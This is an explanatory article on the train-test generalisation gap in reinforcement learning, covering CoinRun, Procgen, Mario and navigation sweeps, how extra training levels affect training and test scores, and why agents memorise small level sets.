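# The train-test gap in reinforcement learning and the implicit curriculum of larger training sets

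## How the train-test gap is defined and measured

In reinforcement learning, the train-test gap, also called the generalisation gap, is the difference between an agent's average score on its training environments and its average score on new environments of the same kind. The gap is often large. An agent can play its training levels of a video game almost without error and still fail many new levels, even ones a human player would handle just as well. Giving the agent more training levels usually narrows the gap. In some games, it also raises the score on the training levels, even though the agent has more of them to master in the same amount of training. The OpenAI researchers who reported this in 2019 attributed it to an "implicit curriculum", an easy-to-hard order of learning that nobody designed.

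### Agents, episodes and returns

An agent is a program that acts in an environment, here a video game. At every step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets a reward, a number that in many games is nearly always zero. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In the experiments below, the policy is a neural network that takes the screen image as input and outputs a probability for each action. An episode is one play from start to finish, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Training searches for a policy that maximizes expected return. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, a teaching text, also defines versions of the return that discount later rewards, and training algorithms generally use one of those. Researchers report scores for these games as undiscounted sums, averaged over many episodes.

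Most of these experiments train the network with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The agent plays for a while under its current policy, then PPO makes the actions that turned out better than expected more probable and the others less so, and the cycle repeats. According to OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, the aim is to get the biggest improvement the latest data allow without taking a step so large that performance collapses, so PPO keeps each new policy close to the old one. The agent learns from its own play rather than from a fixed dataset, so if it dies at the first obstacle, it collects no experience of the second.

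### From a seed to a level

A level is one instance of a game, built by a program called a generator. The generator takes a number, the seed, and uses it to make every random choice about the level, such as where the platforms go, how many enemies appear and which background to paint. The same seed always gives the same level, so a researcher can specify a training set as a range of seeds. *Procgen Benchmark*, the software documentation on PyPI, lists two settings that define this range, the lowest seed and the number of levels. Setting the number of levels to zero makes them unlimited.

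During training, each new episode uses a level drawn uniformly at random from the training set. In the test, the agent plays levels from other seeds without further learning, which is called a zero-shot test. Some earlier work allowed further learning, such as a 2018 benchmark that split the levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* into training and test sets and gave agents a million steps of extra training at test time.

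The training and test levels come from the same generator, so they differ in difficulty only by chance. If the agent does clearly worse on the test levels, the difference must therefore come from its having trained on the other set.

### CoinRun and Procgen

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun to make this comparison. The character starts at the far left of the level and a single coin lies at the far right, with saws, pits and moving enemies in between that kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. The generator picks a difficulty from 1 to 3 with equal odds, which affects the number of sections in the level, their length and height, and the frequency of obstacles. With 2<sup>32</sup> possible seeds, about 4.3 billion, an agent will practically never meet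 a test level during training. They also built two harder games. In CoinRun-Platforms, the agent has to search a larger level for several coins, and in RandomMazes, it sees only the nine-by-nine patch of maze around it.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to Procgen, a suite of 16 generated games including a revised CoinRun, because a single game might be a special case. The other games include a side-scrolling shooter, a maze containing a piece of cheese and a road-crossing game like *Frogger*. All 16 give the agent a 64-by-64-pixel image and the same 15 actions, so one training program works for every game.

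Each game has an easy and a hard mode, which differ in the distribution from which the generator draws levels. Levels within each mode still vary a great deal in difficulty. The designers recommend training on 500 levels for 200 million steps in hard mode, and on 200 levels for 25 million steps in easy mode, which needs roughly an eighth of the computing resources. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses the easy-mode split, training on seeds 0 to 199 and testing on seeds from 200 upwards.

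The suite has known bugs. In the game Jumper, about 7% of levels end after a single action because the player appears on top of an enemy or the goal. The maintainers have left such bugs in place so that new results stay comparable with published ones. On average the bugs lower training and test scores alike, so they affect what counts as a perfect score more than they affect the gap.

### The gap as a formula

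Write R(π, C) for the average return of a policy π over a set of levels C. The usual definition, which Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out in a slightly more general form, is then

gap(π) = R(π, C<sub>train</sub>) − R(π, C<sub>test</sub>)

and moving the terms around gives

test return = training return − gap.

By definition, test return equals training return minus the train-test gap. This doesn't explain why an agent improves, but it helps separate the sources of an improvement. Suppose a researcher trains one agent on a small set of levels and another on a large set, and the second does better at test. The improvement equals the rise in training return plus the amount by which the gap shrank. A larger training set can therefore help by raising training return, narrowing the gap, or both, and the researcher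 can't tell which happened from the test score alone.

The same calculation works for any two agents. In the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues compared Nature-CNN, a three-layer image-processing network from earlier work on Atari games, with the deeper IMPALA-CNN, training each on 500 levels. The coin is the only source of reward, so their scores amount to the percentage of levels solved.

| Network | Training levels | Unseen levels | Gap |
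|---|---|---|---|
| Nature-CNN | 97.85 | 70.54 | 27.31 |
| IMPALA-CNN | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |

The deeper network scores 9.71 points higher at test. Of those points, 8.40 come from a narrower train-test gap and 1.31 from a better training score. The training gain is small, roughly as expected when the training score is already near its ceiling. In a harder game, where agents still fail many of their training levels, the training score can improve much more.

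The gap can be slightly negative. With an unlimited supply of training levels, the deeper network scored 98.11 in training and 98.29 at test, a difference well within the variation between runs.

The gap should be reported with the training and test returns used to calculate it. An agent that acts at random does equally badly on both sets of levels, so its gap is about zero. For this reason, Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure*, recommends comparing every gap with a random agent's return on the same levels. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging methods by test return first and treating the gap as a supplement. They consider the gap useful when assurance matters more than the average score. A cautious user might then choose an algorithm with a lower test return but a much smaller gap, because its performance in training is a better guide to its performance in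 deployment.

### Old levels, new levels and changed generators

For years the standard benchmark in the field was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games. Researchers trained and tested each agent on the same game, so the two terms in the formula are the same quantity and the gap is zero whatever the agent has learned. The agent may have learned to dodge and aim, or it may have memorised which buttons to press in which order, which works just as well in a game that always unfolds the same way. Memorisation here means behaviour that depends on recognising a particular level and therefore fails on a new one.

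The test could not show whether Atari agents had memorised their games. Researchers tried to make memorising harder, for instance with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues call such measures superficial because the agent keeps meeting nearly identical states. Their earlier paper cites experiments on generated mazes in which sticky actions and random starting positions often failed to prevent overfitting, which means fitting the training cases at the expense of new ones.

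Testing on new seeds is stricter than testing on the training levels, but it is still fairly mild because the generator's patterns stay the same and an agent can rely on them. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that learns to run right scores the same as one that learns to go to the coin on every level the generator can make. Testing on a changed generator is stricter still. Researchers call the settings behind a level, such as the size of a maze or the number of enemies, its context. If the training mazes measure between 3 and 25 cells a side, a new maze of 15 cells a side is a test on the same generator, and a maze of 40 is a test on a changed one.

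In an intermediate case, the training and evaluation contexts are entirely separate but overlap in range, as *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. When every evaluation value lies within the limits of the training values, the test measures interpolation. Beyond those limits it measures extrapolation, which is usually what people worry about when they move a robot controller from simulation to the real world.

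The gap is harder to interpret when the test levels come from a different generator than the training levels. Larger mazes, for example, are harder for any agent, so a drop in return mixes the effect of unfamiliarity with the effect of difficulty. If the new levels happen to be easier, the gap may vanish even for an agent that generalises poorly. The train-test gap in the strict sense compares levels from one generator, and a small gap does not show that the agent will generalise to levels from other generators.

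### A training score that rises with more data

In supervised learning, where a program learns from examples with the correct answers attached, a larger training set should narrow the gap between training and test scores. The test score should rise because the program has seen more of the variety in the world. The training score should fall, or at best hold steady, because a network that can fit a few hundred examples one by one, including their quirks, has much less room to do so with a few million.

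Reinforcement learning with a fixed step budget should show the pattern even more strongly. The Procgen experiments trained agents for 200 million steps on each training set, and the sets ranged from 100 to 100,000 levels. That averages 2 million steps per level in the smallest set and 2,000 in the largest. An agent trained on the largest set gets a thousandth of the practice on each level, so one would expect it to play those levels worse.

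In many Procgen games, training return rose with the number of training levels once that number passed a certain threshold, as it had in CoinRun-Platforms a year earlier. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), the announcement of the suite, contrasts this with the usual trend in supervised learning and says the team believed an implicit curriculum was the cause. Neither the Procgen paper nor the earlier CoinRun paper contains an experiment that isolates a curriculum from other explanations.

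### Implicit and explicit curricula

A curriculum is an order of material that makes later parts easier to learn. It is explicit when a designer or an algorithm imposes it on the choice of levels. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies an explicit curriculum to Leaper, Procgen's road-crossing game. The method sorts 300 levels into 81 groups by four measures of difficulty, such as the number of car lanes, and starts the agent in the group that is easiest on all four. Once the agent meets a set criterion, the method moves it to a group that is one step harder on only one measure. The method reads the difficulties from a modified version of Procgen that exposes the level generator's settings.

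An explicit curriculum can adapt during training without sorting levels by difficulty in advance. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) adjusts the probability of sampling each training level as training proceeds, based partly on the error in the agent's predictions of its future reward on that level. It compares the result with uniform sampling.

In an implicit curriculum, every level in the training set remains equally likely throughout training, and any order comes from what the agent manages to learn. It learns easy levels first, because early on those are the only ones where it earns a reward, and harder ones once it has learned something from the easy ones. Cobbe and colleagues knew they could adjust CoinRun's difficulty to the agent's current skill, but chose not to for simplicity. Usage of the term varies, and *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), a thesis, applies "implicit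 curriculum" to the order that Prioritized Level Replay produces. That order is explicit in the sense used here because an algorithm weights the levels.

Right after naming the implicit curriculum, the CoinRun paper adds a second idea, that agents trained on more levels are more likely to learn skills that carry over from one training level to another. This does not depend on the order of the levels. A jump that works on a thousand levels is worth learning even if the agent encounters them in the least helpful order.

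It is still unclear why more levels help, and how much of the improvement comes through each term of the identity. A curriculum is a possible explanation, but enlarging the set does not make the typical level easier, because a random set of 100 levels has, on average, the same mix of easy and hard levels as a random set of 100,000. A practical question is what we can infer from a large gap about an agent and its training, given that an agent can have a small gap whether it has learned the game or learned nothing.

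## What happens to scores as training levels are added

To measure the effect of extra levels, researchers run a sweep, in which they train the same kind of agent from scratch on increasingly large training sets, for the same number of steps each time. For their 2019 paper, the OpenAI team ran sweeps on CoinRun, CoinRun-Platforms and RandomMazes. In all three games, every increase in the number of levels raised the average test score. The training score changed differently in each game. It fell or stayed flat in CoinRun, rose in RandomMazes, and fell by about a quarter in CoinRun-Platforms before climbing past its starting point.

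### CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues trained Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN agents on eight CoinRun training sets, ranging from 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply of levels, where almost every episode uses a new one. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. The team repeated the sweep five times with newly generated training sets and averaged each score over 10,000 episodes. Scores are again roughly the percentage of levels solved.

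| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, unseen | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 99.39 | 66.58 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 97.71 | 84.84 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 97.70 | 95.87 |
| 8,000 | 88.94 | 84.02 | 98.13 | 97.29 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 98.04 | 97.77 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 98.11 | 98.29 |

The agents in the table got very different amounts of practice on each level. The agent with unlimited levels played about 2 million of them, which works out to 128 steps per episode. If episodes are about that long in the other runs too, the agent with 100 levels plays each one some 20,000 times, and the agent with 16,000 levels about 125 times.

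With Nature-CNN, the training score drops by 10.5 points between 100 and 8,000 levels as the network loses the chance to learn each level separately. This is roughly what a supervised-learning researcher would predict. The score then recovers by about two points, which is more than the usual spread between runs but small compared with the drop. With IMPALA-CNN, the training score falls from 99.4 to about 98 and stays there.

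In CoinRun, both networks solve over 99% of their training levels when they have only 100 of them, so the training score has almost no room to rise. CoinRun therefore shows that adding levels doesn't always raise the training score, but it can't show whether extra levels would help an agent that still had a lot to learn about its training set.

The two networks also differ in how much they gain from more levels. They do equally badly on new levels after training on 100, but IMPALA-CNN is 17.5 points ahead after training on 4,000. With 2,000 training levels, it scores 90.92 at test, slightly more than Nature-CNN scores with an unlimited supply. The number of levels an agent needs therefore depends on both the game and the network.

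### CoinRun-Platforms

CoinRun-Platforms leaves far more room for improvement. Each level contains several coins scattered over platforms, with monsters moving among them. The agent gets 1 point per coin and a bonus of 9 for collecting them all. It has 1,000 steps and often has to retrace its path. Cobbe and colleagues added an LSTM, a component that carries information from one step to the next, to the IMPALA-CNN to help the agent remember where it has been. They trained each agent for 2 billion steps, eight times as long as in CoinRun, and did three runs for each training-set size.

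| Training levels | Training return | Test return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.04 | 2.22 | 11.82 |
| 400 | 12.16 | 5.74 | 6.42 |
| 1,600 | 10.36 | 8.91 | 1.45 |
| 6,400 | 11.71 | 11.38 | 0.33 |
| 25,600 | 12.23 | 12.21 | 0.02 |
| 102,400 | 13.84 | 13.75 | 0.09 |
| 409,600 | 15.15 | 15.18 | −0.03 |
| Unlimited | 15.96 | 15.89 | 0.07 |

The agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels scores higher on levels it has never seen (15.89) than the agent trained on 100 levels scores on those 100 levels (14.04), which it practised for an average of 20 million steps each.

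As before, the gain in test return equals the change in training return plus the amount by which the gap shrank. Between 100 and 1,600 levels, training return falls by 3.68 points and the gap shrinks by 10.37, from 11.82 to 1.45, so test return rises by 6.69. The whole gain comes from the narrower gap, which also makes up for the lower training return.

Going from 1,600 levels to an unlimited supply raises test return by almost the same amount again, 6.98 points. This time, 80% of the gain comes from training return, which rises by 5.60 points. The train-test gap was already small and shrinks by only another 1.38 points.

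The result depends on the training-set size at which the comparison starts. From the smallest training set in the table to the largest, test return rises by 13.67 points and training return by only 1.92, or 14% of the test gain. A researcher who had trained only those two agents would have attributed nearly all of the improvement to less overfitting and missed the fall and recovery in between.

The training column dips because training return equals test return plus the gap, and the gap initially shrinks by more than test return grows. With 100 levels, the agent earns 14.04 points on its own levels and only 2.22 on new ones, so roughly 12 of its points depend on having practised those particular levels. With 1,600 levels, it has lost nearly all of those points and gained about 7 that it can also earn on new levels. From then on, the gap stays near zero, and training return rises because test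 return does.

In the lower half of the table, the agent trained on 25,600 levels already plays new levels as well as the ones it trained on, so by the end of training it is not overfitting in the ordinary sense. Yet an unlimited supply of levels adds another 3.7 points to both scores for the same number of steps. A narrower gap can't explain this gain, so the extra levels must have made the agent better at the game, or quicker to learn it.

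### RandomMazes

In RandomMazes, the training score also rises, but at a different number of training levels. The agent gets a fixed reward for reaching the goal and has 500 steps to find it. Cobbe and colleagues used the same type of network as in CoinRun-Platforms and trained it for 256 million steps, with three runs for each training set size.

| Training levels | Training score | Test score | Gap |
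|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.09 | 68.13 | 23.96 |
| 4,000 | 92.94 | 77.79 | 15.15 |
| 8,000 | 98.47 | 83.33 | 15.14 |
| 32,000 | 98.62 | 93.07 | 5.55 |
| 128,000 | 99.06 | 99.10 | −0.04 |
| Unlimited | 98.83 | 99.36 | −0.53 |

For the maze agent, nearly all of the rise in the training score happened by 8,000 levels, when the gap was still 15 points wide. After that, the training score was close to its ceiling and the test score caught up. In CoinRun-Platforms, by contrast, the gap had nearly closed before the training score began to climb. The maze results show that more levels can improve an agent's training score while it is still overfitting.

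The maze sweep starts at 1,000 levels, while the other two start at 100. An agent trained on only 100 mazes might have learned all of them, in which case the maze curve would also dip if it were extended to 100 levels, but the published results don't include maze training sets that small.

The table below shows the same calculation for all three games. A negative number in the training column means the training score fell, but the gap narrowed by more, so the test score still rose.

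| Game and network | Change in training levels | Gain at test | From training score | From narrower gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Nature-CNN | 100 to unlimited | 23.25 | −8.58 | 31.83 |
| CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN | 100 to unlimited | 31.71 | −1.28 | 32.99 |
| RandomMazes | 1,000 to unlimited | 31.23 | 6.74 | 24.49 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | 100 to 1,600 | 6.69 | −3.68 | 10.37 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | 1,600 to unlimited | 6.98 | 5.60 | 1.38 |

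CoinRun-Platforms uses a different scale from the other games, so only the proportions are comparable across rows. The split is also just arithmetic and doesn't identify causes, since a single improvement, such as learning to time jumps, can both raise the training score and narrow the gap.

### The 16 Procgen games

Three related games made by one team are weak evidence for a general pattern, and the Procgen paper was meant to broaden that evidence. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels in each of the 16 games, in hard mode, with 200 million steps and four runs per set size. They published the results as curves without a table of values, so readers can see the overall trends but can't calculate an exact split like the one above.

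In almost every game, the agents strongly overfitted the small training sets. In some games, closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. OpenAI's announcement of the suite also gives a lower figure, 500 to 1,000 levels, for when agents begin to generalise at all. An agent trained on 1,000 levels may therefore do noticeably better than chance on new levels but still far worse than on the levels it trained on.

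The lower figure explains why the benchmark's standard training set has 500 levels. Running the full sweep regularly would take too much compute, so the designers chose a single size near the point where generalisation starts. Most researchers who follow the protocol therefore measure the gap at the steep end of the curve, where it is still large in most games, and learn little about what happens to the training score at 10,000 levels.

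The number of levels needed to close the gap varies with the game. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) compare the Procgen curves for two platform games, Ninja and Climber, with their own sweeps on four tasks from MiniGrid. MiniGrid is a set of simple grid worlds in which an agent opens doors, moves obstacles and looks for a target. About 1,000 levels were enough to close the gap in MiniGrid, compared with more than 10,000 in the two Procgen games. Andres and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of Procgen levels. This is plausible, but the training also differed. The MiniGrid agents trained for 10 to 20 million steps instead of 200 million, using a different method that combines imitation of the agent's own best episodes with a bonus for exploring. It is therefore unclear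 from this comparison how much of the difference comes from the games.

OpenAI's researchers explained the rising training score, which many of the Procgen games reproduced, in three slightly different ways. The 2019 paper attributes the trend to "the implicit curriculum in the distribution of generated levels". The Procgen paper says much the same but adds a condition, that a larger set can help "if the agent learns to generalize even across levels in the training set". In the announcement, the team says it believes that the curriculum comes from "a diverse set of levels". This last version fits the experiment best, because the number and variety of levels change from one training set to the next. The distribution is the same for every training set in a sweep, so it can't explain why 100,000 levels work better than 1,000.

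In an appendix to the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues interpret the same curves in terms of exploration, the agent's search for behaviour that earns a reward. They suggest that exploration is less of an obstacle when levels are more diverse, and they tested the extreme case by training agents on single hard levels. This fits the curriculum idea, since an agent that can't find any reward on a hard level may find some on an easier one. But the curves would look the same if the extra levels helped for another reason.

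In the 2019 sweeps, training scores rose clearly as levels were added in CoinRun-Platforms but not in CoinRun. This is slightly puzzling for the curriculum idea, because CoinRun has three grades of difficulty, which its designers thought made for a useful curriculum. CoinRun-Platforms has no difficulty setting, although some of its levels are drastically easier than others. The ceiling on CoinRun scores is enough to explain the difference, so the result is only weak evidence against a curriculum, but it shows that a built-in range of difficulty doesn't guarantee a rising training score.

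### The step budget

Because the total number of training steps is fixed, agents get less practice on each level as levels are added, so the rise in training return is surprising. The fixed budget also makes the rise harder to interpret, because many agents were still improving when training stopped.

The CoinRun-Platforms scores in the table depend on both how good an agent eventually gets and how fast it gets there, because they were measured at 2 billion steps, which Cobbe and colleagues say was not enough for training to converge. With an unlimited supply of levels, convergence took about 6 billion steps, and the agent ended up with an average of 20 points per level. At 2 billion steps, the best agent in the table had reached about four-fifths of its final score.

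The agent with 100 levels might also have reached 20 points on its training levels if it had trained for another 4 billion steps. In that case, the extra levels only speed up learning, and the rise in training return would disappear in a long enough experiment. Or the agent might have stayed near 14, stuck in habits that more practice would not fix, in which case the extra levels make a lasting difference. Cobbe and colleagues report the longer result only for unlimited levels, so we can't tell from their sweep which is true. An implicit curriculum could produce either outcome.

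This problem is less of a concern for RandomMazes with the largest training sets, where scores are already around 99. But the agent trained on 1,000 mazes, which scored 92, may just have learned more slowly.

Other experiments lengthen training on a fixed set of levels, which mostly improves the training score. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of Heist, a Procgen game about stealing a gem from behind locked doors. After 8 million steps, the agents did no better on new levels than an agent that acted at random. In runs of 25 million steps, the average return on the training levels reached 6.94, about twice what random play earns there, while the return on new levels had not changed. The gap was therefore much smaller at 8 million steps than at 25 million, with the same game and the same 200 levels. However, the longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so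 the number of steps was not the only difference.

Extra training can also make the test score worse. *Rogue-Gym* (2019) describes a small early sweep on a dungeon-exploration game with 10, 20 and 40 training dungeons. More dungeons helped every method, though for one the improvement was not significant. For a PPO agent with a large network, the score on new dungeons gradually fell during training with 10 or 20 dungeons but held steady with 40. Training longer therefore makes the benefit of going from 20 to 40 dungeons look bigger, because the agent with 20 has more time to overfit.

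Two studies from 2026 vary the amount of experience separately from its variety, although neither uses the fixed-step design of the game sweeps. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learn to work together in simulated warehouses from recordings of earlier play. Adding more recordings of the same training tasks raised the score on those tasks, but the score on new tasks levelled off. Adding tasks helped more. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) reports a similar result for policies that navigate unfamiliar places. More training locations raised the success rate, but more data from the same locations made almost no difference. The failure rate fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of locations, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points.

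These results support the usual reading of the test curves in the sweeps, which is that agents with large training sets do better on new levels because their experience is more varied, and that agents with small sets could not have caught up by practising longer. The results are less informative about the training curves. In the warehouse study and in Heist, extra practice on a fixed set did improve the training score, so some of the small-set agents in CoinRun-Platforms may simply have needed more time.

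### Network size and the number of runs

The choice of network can affect how training scores change as levels are added, as well as how high the scores are. Between 100 and 8,000 CoinRun levels, the training score fell by 10.5 points for Nature-CNN, the smaller network, and by 1.3 for IMPALA-CNN. A researcher who had used only Nature-CNN would have concluded that more levels clearly hurt training performance, an effect that is barely visible with IMPALA-CNN.

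The Procgen paper by Cobbe and colleagues compared networks more systematically. It made each layer of IMPALA-CNN two and four times as wide, which multiplies the number of parameters by roughly 4 and 16. Wider networks learned faster on the full range of levels and did better on new levels after training on 500. The small Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train. This comparison covers only training on 500 levels and on the full range, so it doesn't show whether a wider network would start to benefit from extra levels sooner or later than a narrow one. In the 2026 warehouse study, larger models trained on the same recordings also scored higher on both the training tasks and the new ones. A low training score on a large set of levels can therefore mean that the network is too small for such varied levels. With a bigger network, the training score might stay flat or rise as levels are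 added, instead of falling.

Each row for CoinRun-Platforms averages three runs. The fall in training return from 14.04 to 10.36 and the rise to 15.96 are both several times larger than the spread between runs, so the dip is unlikely to be due to chance. The increase from 11.71 to 12.23 between 6,400 and 25,600 levels is well within that spread, so it could be chance. Because each training set is four times the size of the one before, the minimum could be anywhere between 400 and 6,400 levels.

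Small training sets also make the training score noisier, because a random draw of 100 levels can be easier or harder than average. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues generated new sets for each run, which reduces this noise, but five draws are too few to eliminate it.

### Mario levels

In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) applied the basic design of the OpenAI experiments to *Super Mario Bros.* They trained PPO agents on 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 50,000 generated levels, each agent for the same number of steps, and tested them on 1,000 levels outside the training sets.

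They also trained three types of agent with different rewards. All three earn points for reaching each new stretch of a level and for finishing the level. The runner earns nothing else, the killer gets extra points for defeating enemies, and the collector gets extra points for coins and power-ups. The table shows the percentage of new levels that each type won.

| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
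|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

The runner, killer and collector all improve a great deal as training levels increase from 100 to 10,000. Arimura and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in levels multiplies the runner's odds of winning by 3.7, which would raise an even chance to about 79%. The factors are 2.8 for the killer and 4.3 for the collector. These are averages over the whole range. Between 10,000 and 50,000 levels, however, the runner barely improves, the collector gains another 10 points and the killer loses 14.

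The killer's result is the clearest case here of more levels hurting performance. Arimura and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the step budget. With five times as many levels, the agent visits each one a fifth as often, and fighting enemies, which is risky, may take more practice to learn than running past them. The team did not test this by training the killer for longer. They also give no training scores, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from a lower training score and how much from a wider gap. More levels rarely widen the gap in the other sweeps, so a lower training score is the more likely cause. If so, the killer's training score fell as levels were added, the opposite of the rise in CoinRun-Platforms.

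The win rates in the table overstate how reliably the agents win, and they are not comparable with the percentages for CoinRun. Arimura and colleagues let each agent try a level ten times and counted it as won if any attempt succeeded, so an agent with a one-in-ten chance on every level would score 65%. They also kept only test levels with more than ten coins and more than ten enemies, and describe no such filter for the training levels, so the two groups may differ in difficulty. During training, the agents met less-visited levels more often, which evened out the practice but departed slightly from the uniform sampling of the earlier sweeps. These choices don't explain why an agent trained on 10,000 levels wins seven times as many test levels as one trained on 100, since both faced the same test.

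### The kind of level

The sweeps so far vary the number of levels but keep the generator the same. Arimura and colleagues acknowledge that the number of levels does not measure their diversity. Ten thousand levels that differ only in background colour would teach an agent less about jumping than a hundred with different pits.

In *SceneBloom*, Liu, Qin and Wan (2026) trained agents to find objects in a house, using either furnished houses generated by their system or an equal number of scans of real homes. They then tested the agents in scans of real homes. The agents trained in generated houses succeeded more often. Most of this advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues kept the generated rooms but placed the objects in them at random. Random placement arguably makes the rooms more varied, but it removes patterns an agent can use in a real home, such as a nightstand beside a bed.

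In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) compared map generators by training a simulated wheeled robot to reach a goal on four kinds of map: open spaces with scattered obstacles, mazes, networks of irregular corridors, and layouts built from tiles according to rules about which tiles may touch. They trained one policy on each kind and a fifth on an equal mix of all four. Each policy trained for 100 million steps, with new maps every million steps. They tested each policy on 1,000 maps of every kind and averaged the results over three runs.

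The policy trained on open spaces reached the goal on 99.5% of open maps and 3.3% of mazes. On mazes, it mostly drove straight at the goal and hit a wall. Its near-perfect score on open maps leaves little room for a train-test gap on that kind of map, and training on more of them would not have taught it about corridors. The policy trained on mazes reached the goal on 84.6% of open maps. It had learned to move fast between walls, and with no walls nearby it tended to overshoot the goal and circle it until time ran out.

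The mixed policy had the best average over the four kinds of map, 91.5%, against 86.1% for the best specialist. It spent only about a quarter of its episodes on mazes, yet it solved 76.7% of the mazes, compared with 75.1% for the policy trained only on mazes. A difference of 1.6 points over three runs is too small to show that the other maps made it better at mazes. But it did about as well with roughly a quarter of the maze practice, so what it learned on the other maps probably carried over.

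## Why agents memorise small training sets

After training on 100 CoinRun levels, an agent solves nearly all of them but only about two-thirds of new ones. Some policies play both equally well, and agents trained on thousands of levels find them. But an agent trained on 100 levels earns reward only on those levels, where a policy that recognises each level can do at least as well as one that relies on general skill.

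### Hidden information in a fully visible game

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) argues that training on few levels creates a problem that supervised learning doesn't have. In its example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn every map in a fixed set of training zoos, so following the map always works there and training favours it. In a new zoo, the robot may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, peeking would work better, even though it was the worse strategy in every training zoo.

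The map shows exactly where the otters are, so a robot that could read any map would need no other information. Researchers call such a task fully observed. In a partially observed task, the current observation leaves out something important, such as an enemy behind a wall, so a good player has to allow for several possibilities. Ghosh and colleagues show that limited training makes a fully observed task partially observed in effect. The map still contains the information, but the robot hasn't seen enough maps to extract it reliably.

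Many sets of rules can fit everything the agent met in training and still differ on new levels. Ghosh and colleagues formalise this uncertainty with Bayesian reasoning. They start with a prior, which gives each possible set of rules a probability, and update it on the training levels. They then define a game that draws one set of rules from the updated probabilities at the start of each episode and doesn't reveal which. They call this game the epistemic POMDP (partially observed Markov decision process), where "epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge. If the prior is right, a policy's expected return on the test equals its expected return in this game, so the best policy for new levels is the best policy for a game with hidden information.

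Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on a task similar to image classification, in which the agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses a point and guesses again at the same picture. They trained the agent with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. On a new picture, the agent either guessed right at once or repeated the same wrong guess at every step. Training had not discouraged this, because an agent that has learned the labels of its training pictures never needs a second guess.

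For example, suppose that, after training, a new picture has a 70% chance of showing a shirt, 20% a coat and 10% a dress, and that an episode allows 20 guesses.

| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| "Shirt" every time | 6.0 |
| At random every time, with the best fixed odds | 1.6 |
| "Shirt" first, then at random | 0.9 |
| "Shirt", then "coat", then "dress" | 0.4 |

Repeating "shirt" loses 20 points in the 30% of cases where it is wrong, an average of 6. Trying the labels from most to least likely loses one point in 20% of cases and two points in 10%, an average of 0.4, but the agent must remember its earlier guesses. For an agent without memory, Ghosh and colleagues derive a strategy of guessing each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being correct. Here, chances of 70%, 20% and 10% give guessing probabilities of about 52%, 28%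 and 20%. On a training picture, the agent is certain of the label, so these strategies all name it immediately and get the same score, and training does not favour the better ones.

Ghosh and colleagues compared the DQN agent with two variants, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked through the labels in order of confidence. All three performed equally well in training, but both variants did better than the DQN agent on new pictures.

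Making all the agent's choices more random only partly solves the problem, because the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent should be. It should follow its route in a maze like those it trained on, but it may do better to wander in an unfamiliar one. Many algorithms add a bonus for varied behaviour without accounting for this difference. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such a bonus can leave the agent arbitrarily far below the best achievable test return.

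The LEEP algorithm trains four policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels. It penalises each policy for straying from a combined policy, which allows any action that at least one of the four favours. With 200 training levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels of Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same on BigFish, and its train-test gap was smaller in all four games. With only 50 levels of Maze, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of its initial random policy. LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO, though by less, so part of the benefit comes from combining several policies.

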